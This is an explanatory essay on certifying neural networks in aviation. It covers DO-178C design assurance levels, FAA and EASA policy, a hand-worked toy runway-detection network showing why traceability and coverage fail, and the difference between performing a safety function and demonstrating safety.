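# Using Neural Networks for Safety Tasks and Assuring the Safety of Neural Networks

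## How aviation judges software safe, and what a neural network is

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program whose behaviour comes from many numerical weights fitted to data, rather than from rules that a designer wrote. Aerospace researchers have tried DNNs on tasks that protect people. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists runway debris detection, fault diagnosis and on-board collision avoidance among the uses. Safety assurance, meaning the activities and evidence that justify confidence that a system's risks are acceptable, is an older practice, and in aviation it took its present form around programs that people wrote line by line. Whether a network's protective work can count as safety assurance depends on what such assurance requires. Civil aviation is a useful case to examine because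 its regulators grade failures by severity and its committees have written down what a developer must show.

### From a runway alert to an assurance level

Honeywell, an American avionics maker, has developed SURF-A, an alert that warns pilots when a runway is occupied. Reuters' *Airport runway close calls spur hopes for wider adoption of cockpit alert technology* (2025) describes a test flight in which a Boeing 757 was about to land when a voice in the cockpit called "Traffic on runway!" A smaller jet was on the runway, and the pilot broke off the landing. In March 2026 an Air Canada jet and a fire truck collided on a runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York, killing two pilots and injuring more than 40 other people. Daleo (2026), in *3 Phoenix Airports to Test Runway Safety System for Ground Vehicles*, reports that Phoenix plans to study the Honeywell alert for vehicles as well. Honeywell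 Aerospace (2026) expected the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to begin certifying the cockpit version on several Boeing aircraft in the last quarter of 2026. The basic task does not require a neural network, since an ordinary program can compare the positions and speeds that aircraft broadcast.

A hazard assessment starts from the function, whatever software will later carry it out. Engineers write down what the alert is for, how it can go wrong, and what each failure would do to the aircraft and the people in and around it during each phase of flight. The alert can stop working and show the crew a fault message. It can also stop working silently. Or it can sound when the runway is empty, which on approach costs a needless second attempt at landing and late in a take-off might provoke a dangerous attempt to stop. (In one design for such alerts, known as SURF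 IA, they switch off above 80 knots during departure for this kind of reason.)

Each of these effects is a failure condition. The nearest official grading is in the FAA's public-comment draft of *Avionics Supporting Automatic Dependent Surveillance*, a minimum standard for equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The draft does not grade runway-occupied alerts by name, but it covers alerts about traffic conflicts. If the equipment fails to give such an alert without any sign to the crew that something is wrong, the failure condition is "major" when the aircraft is airborne or moving faster than 80 knots on the ground. If the crew knows that the function is gone, the condition is "minor". *Recent Updates on TSOs for Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B)* (Mei, 2023) reports that the FAA issued the final order in June 2023.

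A missing collision warning ranks as major, even though a collision can kill everyone on board, because the missing warning does not itself put another aircraft on the runway. People die only if something else has already gone wrong and the controller and both crews fail to notice it. The FAA draft also states that installing the equipment changes nobody's existing responsibilities, so pilots still have to look out of the window. If an airline relied on the alert alone to land in thick fog, a missing warning would be a much more severe failure condition, even though the software was the same.

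The grade determines the probability target for the failure condition and the component's design assurance level (DAL). The DAL runs from A, the strictest, to E, and sets how rigorously a company must develop and check the component. The effects and probabilities below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular for large aeroplanes. The last column shows how many objectives a developer must meet under DO-178C, the software standard.

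| Failure condition | Effect | Probability target per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; crew too overloaded to rely on; or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload; possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
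| Minor | Slight loss of margin or rise in workload | 10⁻³ or less (for reference; no calculation required) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | E | 0 |

All the probabilities are orders of magnitude, averaged over the whole life of every aeroplane of a type. Suppose 500 aeroplanes each fly 60,000 hours, or 30 million hours in total. A failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁵ per hour would occur about 300 times. One at 10⁻⁷ would occur about three times, and one at 10⁻⁹ would most likely never occur (the expected number is 0.03). In addition to the probability limit, the FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophic condition.

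The pairing of grades with levels applies to large transport aircraft. For small uncrewed aircraft, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, states that level D may be appropriate even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

### Who writes the standards, and how a regulator accepts them

Four documents govern the development of a runway alert, from the idea to the equipment in the cockpit. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes two of them. ARP4761A covers safety assessment and gives methods for finding failure conditions and the combinations of faults that could cause them. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, including how a company turns "warn the crew of an occupied runway" into requirements for particular pieces of equipment and assigns each piece a level. RTCA, a non-profit body in Washington,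 publishes the other two, DO-178C for the alert's software and DO-254 for its electronic hardware, such as a custom chip. Committees drawn largely from industry write all four by consensus, with regulators taking part. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes matching editions.

None of the four documents is law. In the United States, the law for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309, a regulation that sets out what must be true of the aircraft's systems (a major failure condition must be remote, for instance) but leaves open how a manufacturer shows it. The FAA therefore issues advisory circulars that recognise industry documents as a means of compliance, which is a method the regulator accepts for showing that a legal requirement is met. AC 20-115D recognises DO-178, AC 20-152A recognises DO-254, and AC 20-174 recognises ARP4754. The circular *System Design and Analysis* accepts the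 methods of ARP4761. An applicant can propose another method, and the FAA will consider it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency works in much the same way.

Official texts can lag behind the standards. SAE issued ARP4754B and ARP4761A in December 2023, but the FAA's July 2024 roadmap cites the 2010 and 1996 versions they replaced.

### What a level prescribes

If the assessment grades a silent loss of the runway alert as major, the software needs level C and the developer has 62 objectives to meet. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that, in the standard, an objective is a requirement for showing compliance and an activity is a task that helps to meet it. Most of the objectives concern a sequence of steps that Goodloe describes for conventional avionics in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers refine the system's purpose into a specification precise enough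 to check, of the form "if these conditions hold and the program runs, this result follows". Programmers write code to the specification, usually under conservative rules that keep its memory use predictable. At every step, someone has to show which requirement the new work serves. Testers then run the program against the requirements and measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

The levels differ in how thorough this work must be, and test coverage is the clearest example. Suppose the alert's code contains the line *if the runway is occupied and touchdown is less than 30 seconds away, sound the alert*. At level C, the tests must execute every statement, and a single test with both conditions true is enough for this line. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, so the developer needs a second test in which the alert stays quiet. At level A, the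 tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the runway condition false and one with only the time condition false. Level D doesn't require developers to measure code coverage. At higher levels, someone other than the author must also do more of the checking, which is why A is much harder than B although it adds only two objectives.

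This procedure does not measure how often the software fails. A pump or a chip wears out, and engineers can estimate its failure rate from experience. Software does not wear out, but if the alert's code contains a wrong formula for the time to touchdown, it will give the wrong answer every time the same circumstances arise, so developers need to find the mistake before the aircraft enters service. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It allows developers to rely instead on disciplined development, with more discipline where a malfunction would do more damage.

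Aviation is reluctant to measure software failure rates because the tests would take too long. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a program fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one test rig. The target for a major condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would need 300,000 hours, or 34 years on one rig. A large test programme could manage that, but only if the test conditions matched real operations. "Level C" therefore describes the work that went into the software. The 10⁻⁵ target applies to the failure condition, and nobody may treat it as the failure rate of level C software.

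### A neural network small enough to work out by hand

Some vehicles on an airfield don't broadcast their position, which makes the alert's job harder. A camera might see them, but writing rules that pick out a truck in a picture is very difficult. Goodloe observes that engineers don't know how to write a checkable specification for this kind of perception, and that they use machine learning because it currently performs best.

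A real network would take in the brightness of many thousands of pixels. The toy version here takes two numbers between 0 and 1: x₁, for how sharply a patch of the picture stands out from the tarmac, and x₂, for how large the patch is. Its output, p, is a score between 0 and 1 for "the runway is occupied". For a picture with x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, the whole calculation is:

- h₁ = max(0, 1.0 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.8
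- h₂ = max(0, −1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.5 + 0) = 0.2
- z = 2.0 × 0.8 − 1.0 × 0.2 − 1.0 = 0.4
- p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) ≈ 0.60

The multipliers are the weights. The constants added at the end of each sum are biases, which people often count as weights too, making nine in all. The intermediate values h₁ and h₂ form a "hidden layer". Without a nonlinear step such as taking the maximum with zero, any number of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. The last line converts z to a value between 0 and 1. In this example, the alert sounds if the designer has set it to sound above 0.5.

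A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the weights. In supervised training, the most common kind, the weights start at arbitrary values and the developer supplies examples with the right answers attached. Suppose the picture above shows a truck, so the right answer is 1. The output of 0.60 is 0.40 too low. The algorithm works out how much each weight contributed to the error and moves it a little in the direction that reduces the error. With a step size of 0.5, the weight on h₁ goes from 2.0 to about 2.16, the weight on h₂ from −1.0 to −0.96 and the last bias from −1.0 to −0.80. The network then gives 0.68 for the same picture. (A full step would also adjust the hidden layer's weights.) Training repeats this over thousands or millions of examples until the errors stop shrinking.

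A "deep" network has several hidden layers. Goodloe mentions networks with thousands of nodes like h₁ in more than a hundred layers. The arithmetic at each node is still this simple, but no line of any specification explains why a weight should be 2.16. This is the underlying reason DNNs have trouble with DO-178C.

A network can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold some examples back to test for generalisation, the ability to give the right output for inputs that were not in the training data. They usually report test accuracy, the share of held-back examples that the network gets right, but this can be badly misleading. If 50 of 1,000 held-back pictures show an occupied runway, a program that always answers "clear" is 95 per cent accurate. A network that misses 15 of the 50 and raises five false alarms is 98 per cent accurate, even though it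 misses 30 per cent of the occupied runways.

Accuracy also does not convert into a probability of failure per flight hour, because it is measured per picture rather than per hour of flying. A camera delivers many pictures a second, and a network that misses a truck in one frame will probably miss it in the next, so the errors are not independent and one cannot simply multiply their probabilities. The held-back pictures may also differ from what the aircraft meets in service, for example if they were all taken at dry airfields in daylight. Goodloe concludes that the best available argument for inputs the network has never seen is a statistical one.

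### Networks frozen before use and networks that keep learning

In the toy example, the network was trained before it was used, and most proposals for aircraft keep to that order. The developer fixes the weights after training, so the same input gives the same output on every flight. Dmitriev and colleagues analyze only networks of this kind. The alternative is online learning, in which the weights keep changing during operation. A runway camera that adjusted itself after every landing might adapt to a new airport, but it might also gradually start to miss trucks.

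The FAA calls the two kinds "learned" and "learning" AI and plans to treat them differently. A frozen network can go through assurance once, before it enters service. Its developer may collect data in flight and train a better version on the ground, but each new version has to go through assurance again, which limits how often the network can be updated. A network that keeps learning has no final version to examine, so assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, perhaps through continuous monitoring or repeated certification. The agency gave that problem lower priority in 2024 and expected it to remain at the research stage for more than three years. From here on, "network" means a frozen one unless stated otherwise.

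## Performing a safety function and demonstrating safety are different claims

Suppose an airline fits its aircraft with a camera-based runway alert that runs on a frozen neural network. The airline can truthfully tell passengers that a neural network now helps to protect them, but this doesn't mean anyone has shown the alert to be safe. People easily mistake the first claim for the second, partly because several terms that sound alike describe different things.

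### Five terms applied to one alert

A *safety function* is a task meant to prevent or reduce harm. Warning the crew about a truck on the runway is a safety function as soon as an engineer proposes it, and it remains one even if the network detects trucks poorly.

A *safety-critical function* is a task whose failure can cause serious harm, whatever its purpose. The runway alert becomes safety-critical if crews rely on it to land in fog. Many safety-critical functions serve a purpose other than protection. For example, the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces are there to fly it.

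*Safety assurance* is the work and evidence that justify confidence in the alert. It would include the hazard assessment, records of where the training pictures came from, tests at airfields not shown in those pictures, and a study of what crews do when the alert is wrong. A prototype installed in a test aircraft performs a safety function on its first flight, when almost none of this work has been done.

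*Compliance* means meeting a particular set of requirements. The developer might comply with section 25.1309, the level C objectives of DO-178C, or both. *Certification* is the regulator's formal decision to approve a product after examining the evidence of compliance. The FAA approves aircraft and equipment rather than software by itself, so the network could only be approved as part of a larger product.

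Compliance with a standard usually provides assurance, because committees write standards for that purpose, but SAE lists ensuring the safety of an aircraft design and showing compliance with regulations as separate aims of ARP4754B. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains why compliance may not ensure safety. A general standard may require too much of a particular system in some areas and too little in others. Because the standard doesn't explain why meeting its objectives makes a system safe, nobody may notice the gap, and the regulator can certify a system that it should have refused. The unstated reasoning seems to have worked well so far for conventional avionics, but the committee that wrote DO-178C did not have neural networks in mind.

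### What the confidence is about

Definitions of assurance differ on what people are supposed to be confident of. The FAA's 2024 roadmap includes all the activities and artifacts (the documents and data that the work produces) that give "sufficient justification that the risks are acceptable". The avionics standards define it more narrowly. In DO-178C, assurance means planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a product or process satisfies given requirements. ARP4754 uses the term "development assurance" for the actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognizes ARP4754A only for setting up such a process and does not accept that every aircraft developed this way is safe.

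*Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) quotes two further definitions from academic safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues define assurance as "justified confidence or certainty in a system's capabilities, including its safety", and Habli and colleagues describe it as "concerned with demonstrating confidence in a system's safety". The paper builds on both and defines assurance as everything done over a system's life to support an argument that the system has met its safety requirements or targets.

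Suppose the runway alert must report any object more than a metre high, and the network does this perfectly, but an aircraft hits a baggage trailer less than a metre high. The developer had good grounds for confidence that the network met its requirements. Under the FAA's broader wording, somebody should also have asked whether those requirements left an unacceptable risk. ARP4754 covers that question by calling for companies to validate requirements as well as check the design against them, but under DO-178C developers mostly take the requirements as given.

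McDermid's word "justified" is also useful, because Habli's wording, read literally, would let a company demonstrate confidence that it had no good reason to hold, though Habli surely doesn't intend this. Habli's word "demonstrating" implies an audience, which McDermid's definition leaves out. A developer may have excellent private reasons to trust the alert, but a regulator needs to be able to examine them.

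None of these definitions mentions what the system is for. Whether engineers are assuring a collision alarm or a cabin oven, they have to explain what risk remains and why anyone should believe it is acceptable.

### "Safety of AI" and "AI for safety"

The FAA began its roadmap to address how to assure the safety of AI aboard aircraft. It widened the scope when it saw that AI might also make aviation safer, and gave each subject its own chapter. "Safety of AI" covers how a designer can show that a component that learned its task will perform it acceptably. "AI for Safety" mostly concerns tools and processes. The agency's first priority in that chapter, and in its view the most mature use, is searching operational data for events and patterns that tend to precede accidents. Its second priority is using AI to help write software, test it and trace its requirements. In the longer term, AI might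 review compliance reports for gaps, since a modern aircraft is too complex for any one person to read and remember everything about its design.

The two headings separate questions about a system, so one system can fall under both. The runway camera is clearly AI for safety in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but someone still has to assure it before it flies, so the questions in the FAA's first chapter apply to it as much as to a network that steers the aircraft. Office tools need scrutiny too, because the FAA warns that AI can generate false or misleading content and holds companies responsible for their products and evidence of compliance however they produced the documents.

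The agency blurs its own distinction in one place, the research objective for "AI for Safety", which is to use AI "to assure and improve safety". Assuring safety requires different evidence from improving it. A data-mining program that finds a neglected hazard improves safety if somebody then acts on the finding. To assure safety with the same program, an analyst would also need reason to think it had not missed other hazards.

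The FAA labelled the roadmap "Version I" and promised periodic updates, but it does not appear to have published a second version by late 2026. In September 2026, the FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency*, a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in Kuala Lumpur, repeated the two-part theme and added that when organisations deploy AI to enhance safety, "the AI systems themselves become safety-critical components".

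The warning is helpful but too sweeping as a rule. The paper's main example is a platform that flags risks in safety data from across the industry, with a language model to help analysts query it. If the platform misses a pattern, analysts who are still looking for themselves have lost some help, but if they have stopped looking, the pattern may go unnoticed until an accident.

The FAA has been slower to issue detailed policy. The roadmap scheduled position papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026 and gave no date for advisory circulars. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no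 drafts, although the agency could have issued or withdrawn some before then.

### A tempting argument in four steps

Someone who wanted to get from the runway camera's purpose to its assured safety might argue like this:

1. The network performs a safety function.
2. It does well in tests.
3. So the aircraft is safer with it than without it.
4. So its safety is assured.

The first step is acceptable if "performs" means only that a designer has given the network a protective job. If it means that the network does the job successfully, the first step assumes what the second is supposed to show. The second step depends on measurement. Setting aside how much a good test score can prove, suppose that the tests were careful and that the network missed 10 per cent of the vehicles in them.

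The third step requires facts that testing the network alone cannot provide. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. When a vehicle is on the runway, crews without an alert fail to notice it 2 per cent of the time. With the network in use, danger remains when both the crew and the network miss the vehicle.

| Situation | Crew misses the vehicle | Network misses it too, when the crew has | Both miss it |
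|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 2% | – | 2% |
| Alert; crew as watchful as before | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Alert; crew relies on it somewhat | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Alert; crew relies on it heavily | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Alert; crew watchful; fog hides vehicles from both | 2% | 70% | 1.4% |

If crews stay as watchful as before, the alert cuts the danger to a tenth of its original level, but if they rely on it so much that they miss a quarter of the vehicles, the aircraft is less safe than it was without the alert, even though the network performs exactly as it did in its tests. The break-even point is a crew miss rate of 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of 10 per cent is the original 2 per cent.

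The fog row shows the effect of operating conditions. A network can miss only 10 per cent of vehicles overall and still miss most of those that a pilot would miss, because the same weather obscures them from both the pilot and the camera. The alert's benefit depends on the network's miss rate when the crew has already missed a vehicle. The average test score does not show this rate, and such cases may be rare in the test set. If the network misses 70 per cent of the vehicles that the crew misses, crews can become only slightly less vigilant before the alert does net harm, which happens once their own miss rate passes about 2.9 per cent.

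False alarms are a failure that the aircraft did not have before. Suppose a vehicle is on the runway for one landing in 100,000. Over five million landings, the runway will be occupied 50 times, and a crew that misses 2 per cent of vehicles will miss one. The alert has a nine in ten chance of catching that one. If it also sounds falsely once in every thousand landings, it will cause 5,000 needless go-arounds over the same period. The alert is worthwhile only if an unnoticed vehicle is at least about 5,600 times as dangerous as a needless go-around. That may well be true, but it needs to be shown. Crews who hear thousands of false alarms may also begin to ignore real ones.

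The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned Asian and Pacific authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in their operating context, and that people may trust their outputs too much or too little. It added that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

Even if the third step is true and the aircraft is safer, the fourth doesn't follow. One reason is that the lower risk may still be unacceptable. If an older runway alert failed silently once in 10,000 flight hours and a network-based replacement does so once in 50,000, the replacement fails one-fifth as often but still misses the target of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for a major failure condition.

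The two claims also differ because safety depends on how the system behaves in use, while assurance depends on people's grounds for expecting that behaviour. Two companies could install the same network, with identical weights, in the same type of aircraft. One might have trained it, kept its records and tested it at 40 airfields in all weathers, while the other found the file on an old server. The risk to passengers would be identical, but only the first company could offer much assurance.

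Even a regulator can be asked what grounds it has for believing that the AI it uses is safe. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reports that Democrats in Congress wanted government auditors to review how the FAA had assessed the risks of its own tool.

### The case for counting the benefit

One serious reply is that a demonstrable safety benefit should count even without full assurance. Assurance takes money and time, and equipment protects nobody if no one can afford to certify it. For the owner of a 40-year-old light aircraft, the realistic alternative to a slightly less assured warning device is often no device at all. If a device would clearly prevent accidents, holding it back until every objective has been met also leads to deaths, even though no accident report will list the missing device as a cause. EASA at least accepts that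 some AI applications bring a demonstrable benefit, including improvements that conventional methods can't achieve.

The rules for large aeroplanes leave little room for this reasoning, because the FAA applies section 25.1309 even to optional equipment on board. On smaller aircraft, the FAA has in effect been testing the argument for a decade. According to the FAA (2022), the agency first simplified design approval for angle-of-attack indicators, which show pilots how close the wing is to stalling. It judged the result a success and extended the approach to other equipment.

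AOPA, an American association for pilots and aircraft owners, endorsed a draft of the wider policy. It argued that easier installation could help reduce loss-of-control accidents, which made up 40 per cent of fatal accidents in general aviation.

The final policy, the FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016), applies to equipment that no regulation requires but is meant to make flying measurably safer, such as traffic and terrain warnings, smoke detectors, extra fuel gauges and autopilots. It covers small aeroplanes and helicopters but excludes large transport aeroplanes and uncrewed aircraft.

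Approval requirements are much lighter when the failure condition is no worse than minor. The applicant proposes an industry standard for the design, which the FAA can accept in whole or in part. The applicant then certifies that the equipment meets the standard, and the FAA may issue a letter of approval based on that statement. Inspectors do not have to audit the factory first. The letter makes the equipment eligible for installation but does not approve the installation.

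The FAA is much stricter about failure effects. In the safety evaluation, applicants must assume that the equipment will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the aircraft and crew can cope with the result. They must consider misleading information as well as loss of function. The FAA may want a more robust evaluation for unproven technology or for anything that can directly control the aircraft, and a trained network would probably count as unproven. If a failure condition is worse than minor, the applicant must show that the installation meets the ordinary system safety rules, with hazards prevented or reduced to an acceptable level.

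Assuming failure is attractive for neural networks because nobody then needs to estimate how often the runway camera will miss a truck, which is very hard to do. It is enough to show that the aircraft is no worse off when the camera does miss one. But that depends on the crew, and the FAA tries to keep crews behaving as they would without the device. The equipment's limitations must include a statement such as "No operational credit may be taken", meaning that pilots may not use the device to justify flying in conditions that would otherwise be off limits. A placard may warn them not to use it as a primary instrument. The FAA also expects the equipment to show the pilot whether it is working. These precautions are sensible, but a notice on the panel cannot guarantee that pilots won't come to depend on a device that has been right for years. If they do, the crew's own miss rate rises, as in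 the table above, and a failure classified as minor may no longer be minor.

The FAA also asks for strikingly little proof of benefit. It expects the benefits to exceed the risks, and recommends a database of deliveries and user feedback to evaluate effectiveness once the equipment is in service, "when practical". So the policy almost reverses the argument for counting benefits. An applicant must show evidence that failure will do little harm, while the case for the benefit rests largely on engineering judgement until the equipment has flown for a while.

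The best support for the opposing case comes from the FAA's list of helicopter equipment that qualifies for relief. It lets developers work to a lower design assurance level than the failure condition would normally call for:

| Helicopter equipment | Usual level | Level allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic collision avoidance | C | D |
| Wire strike detection | C | D |
| Bird strike detection | C | D |
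| Autopilot or stability augmentation | A, unless flight tests show milder effects | B |

Moving from Level C to Level D removes more than half of the DO-178C objectives a developer must meet. The FAA accepts this lower development rigour for these products, citing their contribution to safety, even though the assessed failure condition is still major.

But the level may not fall below D, and the terrain warnings, attitude displays and autopilots on the list earn no credit towards equipment that the regulations require. The FAA accepts that level D gives less confidence than level C, and has decided that this is enough for supplementary equipment on certain aircraft. That is a defensible choice about how much assurance to require. Under the reasoning behind NORSEE, a neural network's benefit could justify asking for less evidence, but it would not count as evidence itself.

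### Emergency braking and the European "safety component"

In cars, the protective task and the assurance of the equipment fall under different documents. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. It is subject to ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for the electronics in road vehicles. The scope of the current edition, in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), covers hazards from "malfunctioning behaviour" but "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems" (electrical and electronic systems). An earlier wording, in an excerpt from BSI, the British standards body, adds that this holds even for systems with separate performance standards, such as active and passive safety systems and brake systems.

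ISO 26262 tells manufacturers to analyse and control malfunctioning behaviour, such as a memory fault that makes a car brake hard on an empty motorway. But a car can also hit a pedestrian when every component works as designed, because the system's normal performance is too poor for the camera and its network to pick out someone in dark clothes at night. A manufacturer could do excellent work under ISO 26262 and still sell an emergency brake that prevents few accidents. Another could sell one that prevents many accidents while neglecting the faults that cause violent false braking. The claims that a system prevents collisions and that it meets the functional safety standard are therefore independent, and a buyer would want both to be true.

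(A companion standard, ISO 21448, deals with hazards that arise when a system has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation. With a trained network the boundary is hard to draw, since nobody wrote down exactly which pedestrians it was designed to see.)

The European Union's AI Act brings the two ideas together in one legal definition. In the text that the EU adopted in 2024, a component counts as a "safety component" if it fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The first half looks at purpose and the second at the effect of failure, so they correspond closely to a safety function and a safety-critical function. Either is enough. (The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, so the wording and dates that now apply may differ.)

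Under the 2024 text, an AI system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, arrange human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. A company that advertises its network as a safeguard may therefore give regulators a reason to ask for more evidence. Under NORSEE, by contrast, a protective purpose can lead to lighter requirements.

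The Act applies these duties to aircraft indirectly, by amending the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation rules take its high-risk requirements into account. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness to do this. The agency wants the amount of assurance work to reflect both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". The runway camera would therefore need more evidence as crews came to depend on it, even if its neural network's weights stayed the same.

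## What assessing a neural network against avionics standards involves

Suppose an airline flies with the runway camera although nobody has assessed its neural network. The airline has little way of knowing how good the network is. The developer never wrote down which vehicles the camera must find, at what distance and in what weather, so an inspector has nothing to compare its behaviour with. Nobody has checked whether the training pictures resemble the airfields where the aircraft lands, or whether the network does things no one asked for. The developer also measured its accuracy on an office workstation, while the aircraft runs it on a different chip that may round numbers differently. An assessment against a standard, which checks a component objective by objective, should close such gaps. DO-178C closes some of them for a neural network, but at one important point a developer can meet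 the standard's requirement without learning anything about the network.

### DO-178C and a network with nine weights

DO-178C uses two levels of requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, such as "sound the alert when a vehicle more than a metre high is on the runway". Low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them without asking further questions.

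The high-level requirements are fairly easy to write for the toy network that scores a patch of a picture by its contrast (x₁) and size (x₂). They need to state a detection rate, because no developer can promise that a network will find every vehicle. Testers can use held-back pictures to check a requirement such as "Find at least 95 per cent of vehicles in daylight", so the developer can meet the objective of testing the software against it.

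Dmitriev and colleagues propose using the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. The toy network's four lines of arithmetic are precise enough to program from, and a reviewer can easily check that the code matches them. But DO-178C also requires developers to trace each low-level requirement to a high-level one, so somebody has to explain what each weight is for.

The weight of −1.0 on the hidden value h₂ keeps the alert quiet both when a large, faint cloud shadow crosses the runway (x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 1.0, score 0.15) and when a large grey truck is there (x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 1.0, score 0.45). If the developer sets the weight to zero, the alert sounds for the truck but also for the shadow. The weight helps the network meet one requirement but makes it violate another, and nobody chose it for either purpose. In a real network, each output depends on a vast number of such weights, and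 Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve the traceability objectives.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, and is meant to reveal code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer left in a line that mutes the alert on one particular test aircraft, no requirement would mention it, so no test would trigger it, and the coverage tool would report a line that never ran. The toy network has no such line. A single picture runs all its arithmetic, so one test achieves the full statement coverage that level C requires. If the programmer writes each "maximum with zero" as an if-statement, two pictures are enough even for level A. The truck from the original example (0.8, 0.5) makes both hidden sums positive and sounds the alert, while a small faint mark (0.3, 0.1) makes both negative and leaves the alert silent. Together they make every decision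 come out both ways, which is sufficient because each decision contains only one condition.

The network gets both pictures right. Yet whenever both hidden values are positive, its sums combine to

z = 2(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) − (−x₁ + 2x₂) − 1 = 3x₁ − 2.

The size of the patch cancels out over a large part of the network's range, so the output there does not depend on how big an object is, and the network misses the grey truck. Elsewhere it gives a false alert for a scrap of white paper (1.0, 0.1, score 0.55). None of this behaviour comes from a requirement, yet the coverage report shows 100 per cent. Unwanted behaviour in ordinary software is often in a branch that the tests missed, but in a network it comes from the numerical parameters, and every test uses all of them.

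This also happens in full-size networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment on deep networks in which one randomly chosen input achieved 100 per cent code coverage. Researchers have proposed instead measuring how many of the network's nodes a test activates, but the truck picture alone activates both hidden nodes of the toy network, so the simplest of these measures would not help here either.

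DO-178C relies mainly on traceability and coverage to expose unintended behaviour, so such behaviour may go undetected in a network where neither method works. Industry has accepted this for some years. In 2021 a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE published AIR6988, a "statement of concerns" about AI in aeronautical systems. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, AIR6988 concluded that traditional development assurance is not sufficient by itself for machine learning.

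### A runway sign reader at level D

A developer can still get through level D, because at that level the standard hardly looks inside the software. It does not ask for low-level requirements, so nobody has to trace them, and it does not ask for structural coverage. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried this out on a hypothetical runway sign classifier. A forward-facing camera takes pictures while the aircraft taxis. A network of a widely used design, YOLOv2, finds each sign and labels it as a mandatory instruction (red) or information (yellow), and ordinary text-recognition software then reads it. They considered three uses for the same network:

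| Variant | What it does | Why it gets its level | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight bag | Reads signs aloud to the pilot | The pilot still sees the signs and controls the aircraft | D |
| Safety monitor | Warns the crew at signs such as "do not enter", then brakes if they don't react | It can act by itself, but the pilot can override it | C |
| Autonomy | Tells an autonomous aircraft where it is and where it may go | Nobody else is reading the signs | B or A, depending on the aircraft |

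They built the flight-bag version and chose the numbers in its requirements arbitrarily. One requirement is to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision of at least 95 per cent. They used the flight simulator FlightGear to generate about 1,000 pictures at four American airports and kept 500. Of these, they used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation (comparing versions during development) and 30 per cent for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from YouTube videos of taxiing aircraft. Average precision on the real and synthetic test pictures combined exceeded 99 per cent.

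Of the 26 objectives at level D, the study goes through the 11 that concern development and verification. The rest cover matters such as planning and quality assurance, which a neural network hardly changes. Reviewers checked the requirements and training pictures for accuracy and consistency. Testers sorted the test pictures into folders by requirement so that a reviewer could see that each requirement had a test. They also added abnormal cases, such as poor light and objects that have text but are not signs. Two objectives are met by definition because the same document serves as both the system requirements and the software requirements. The team left out three others, reasoning that conventional methods would meet them.

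I find no obvious flaw in the claim that a developer can meet the level D objectives.

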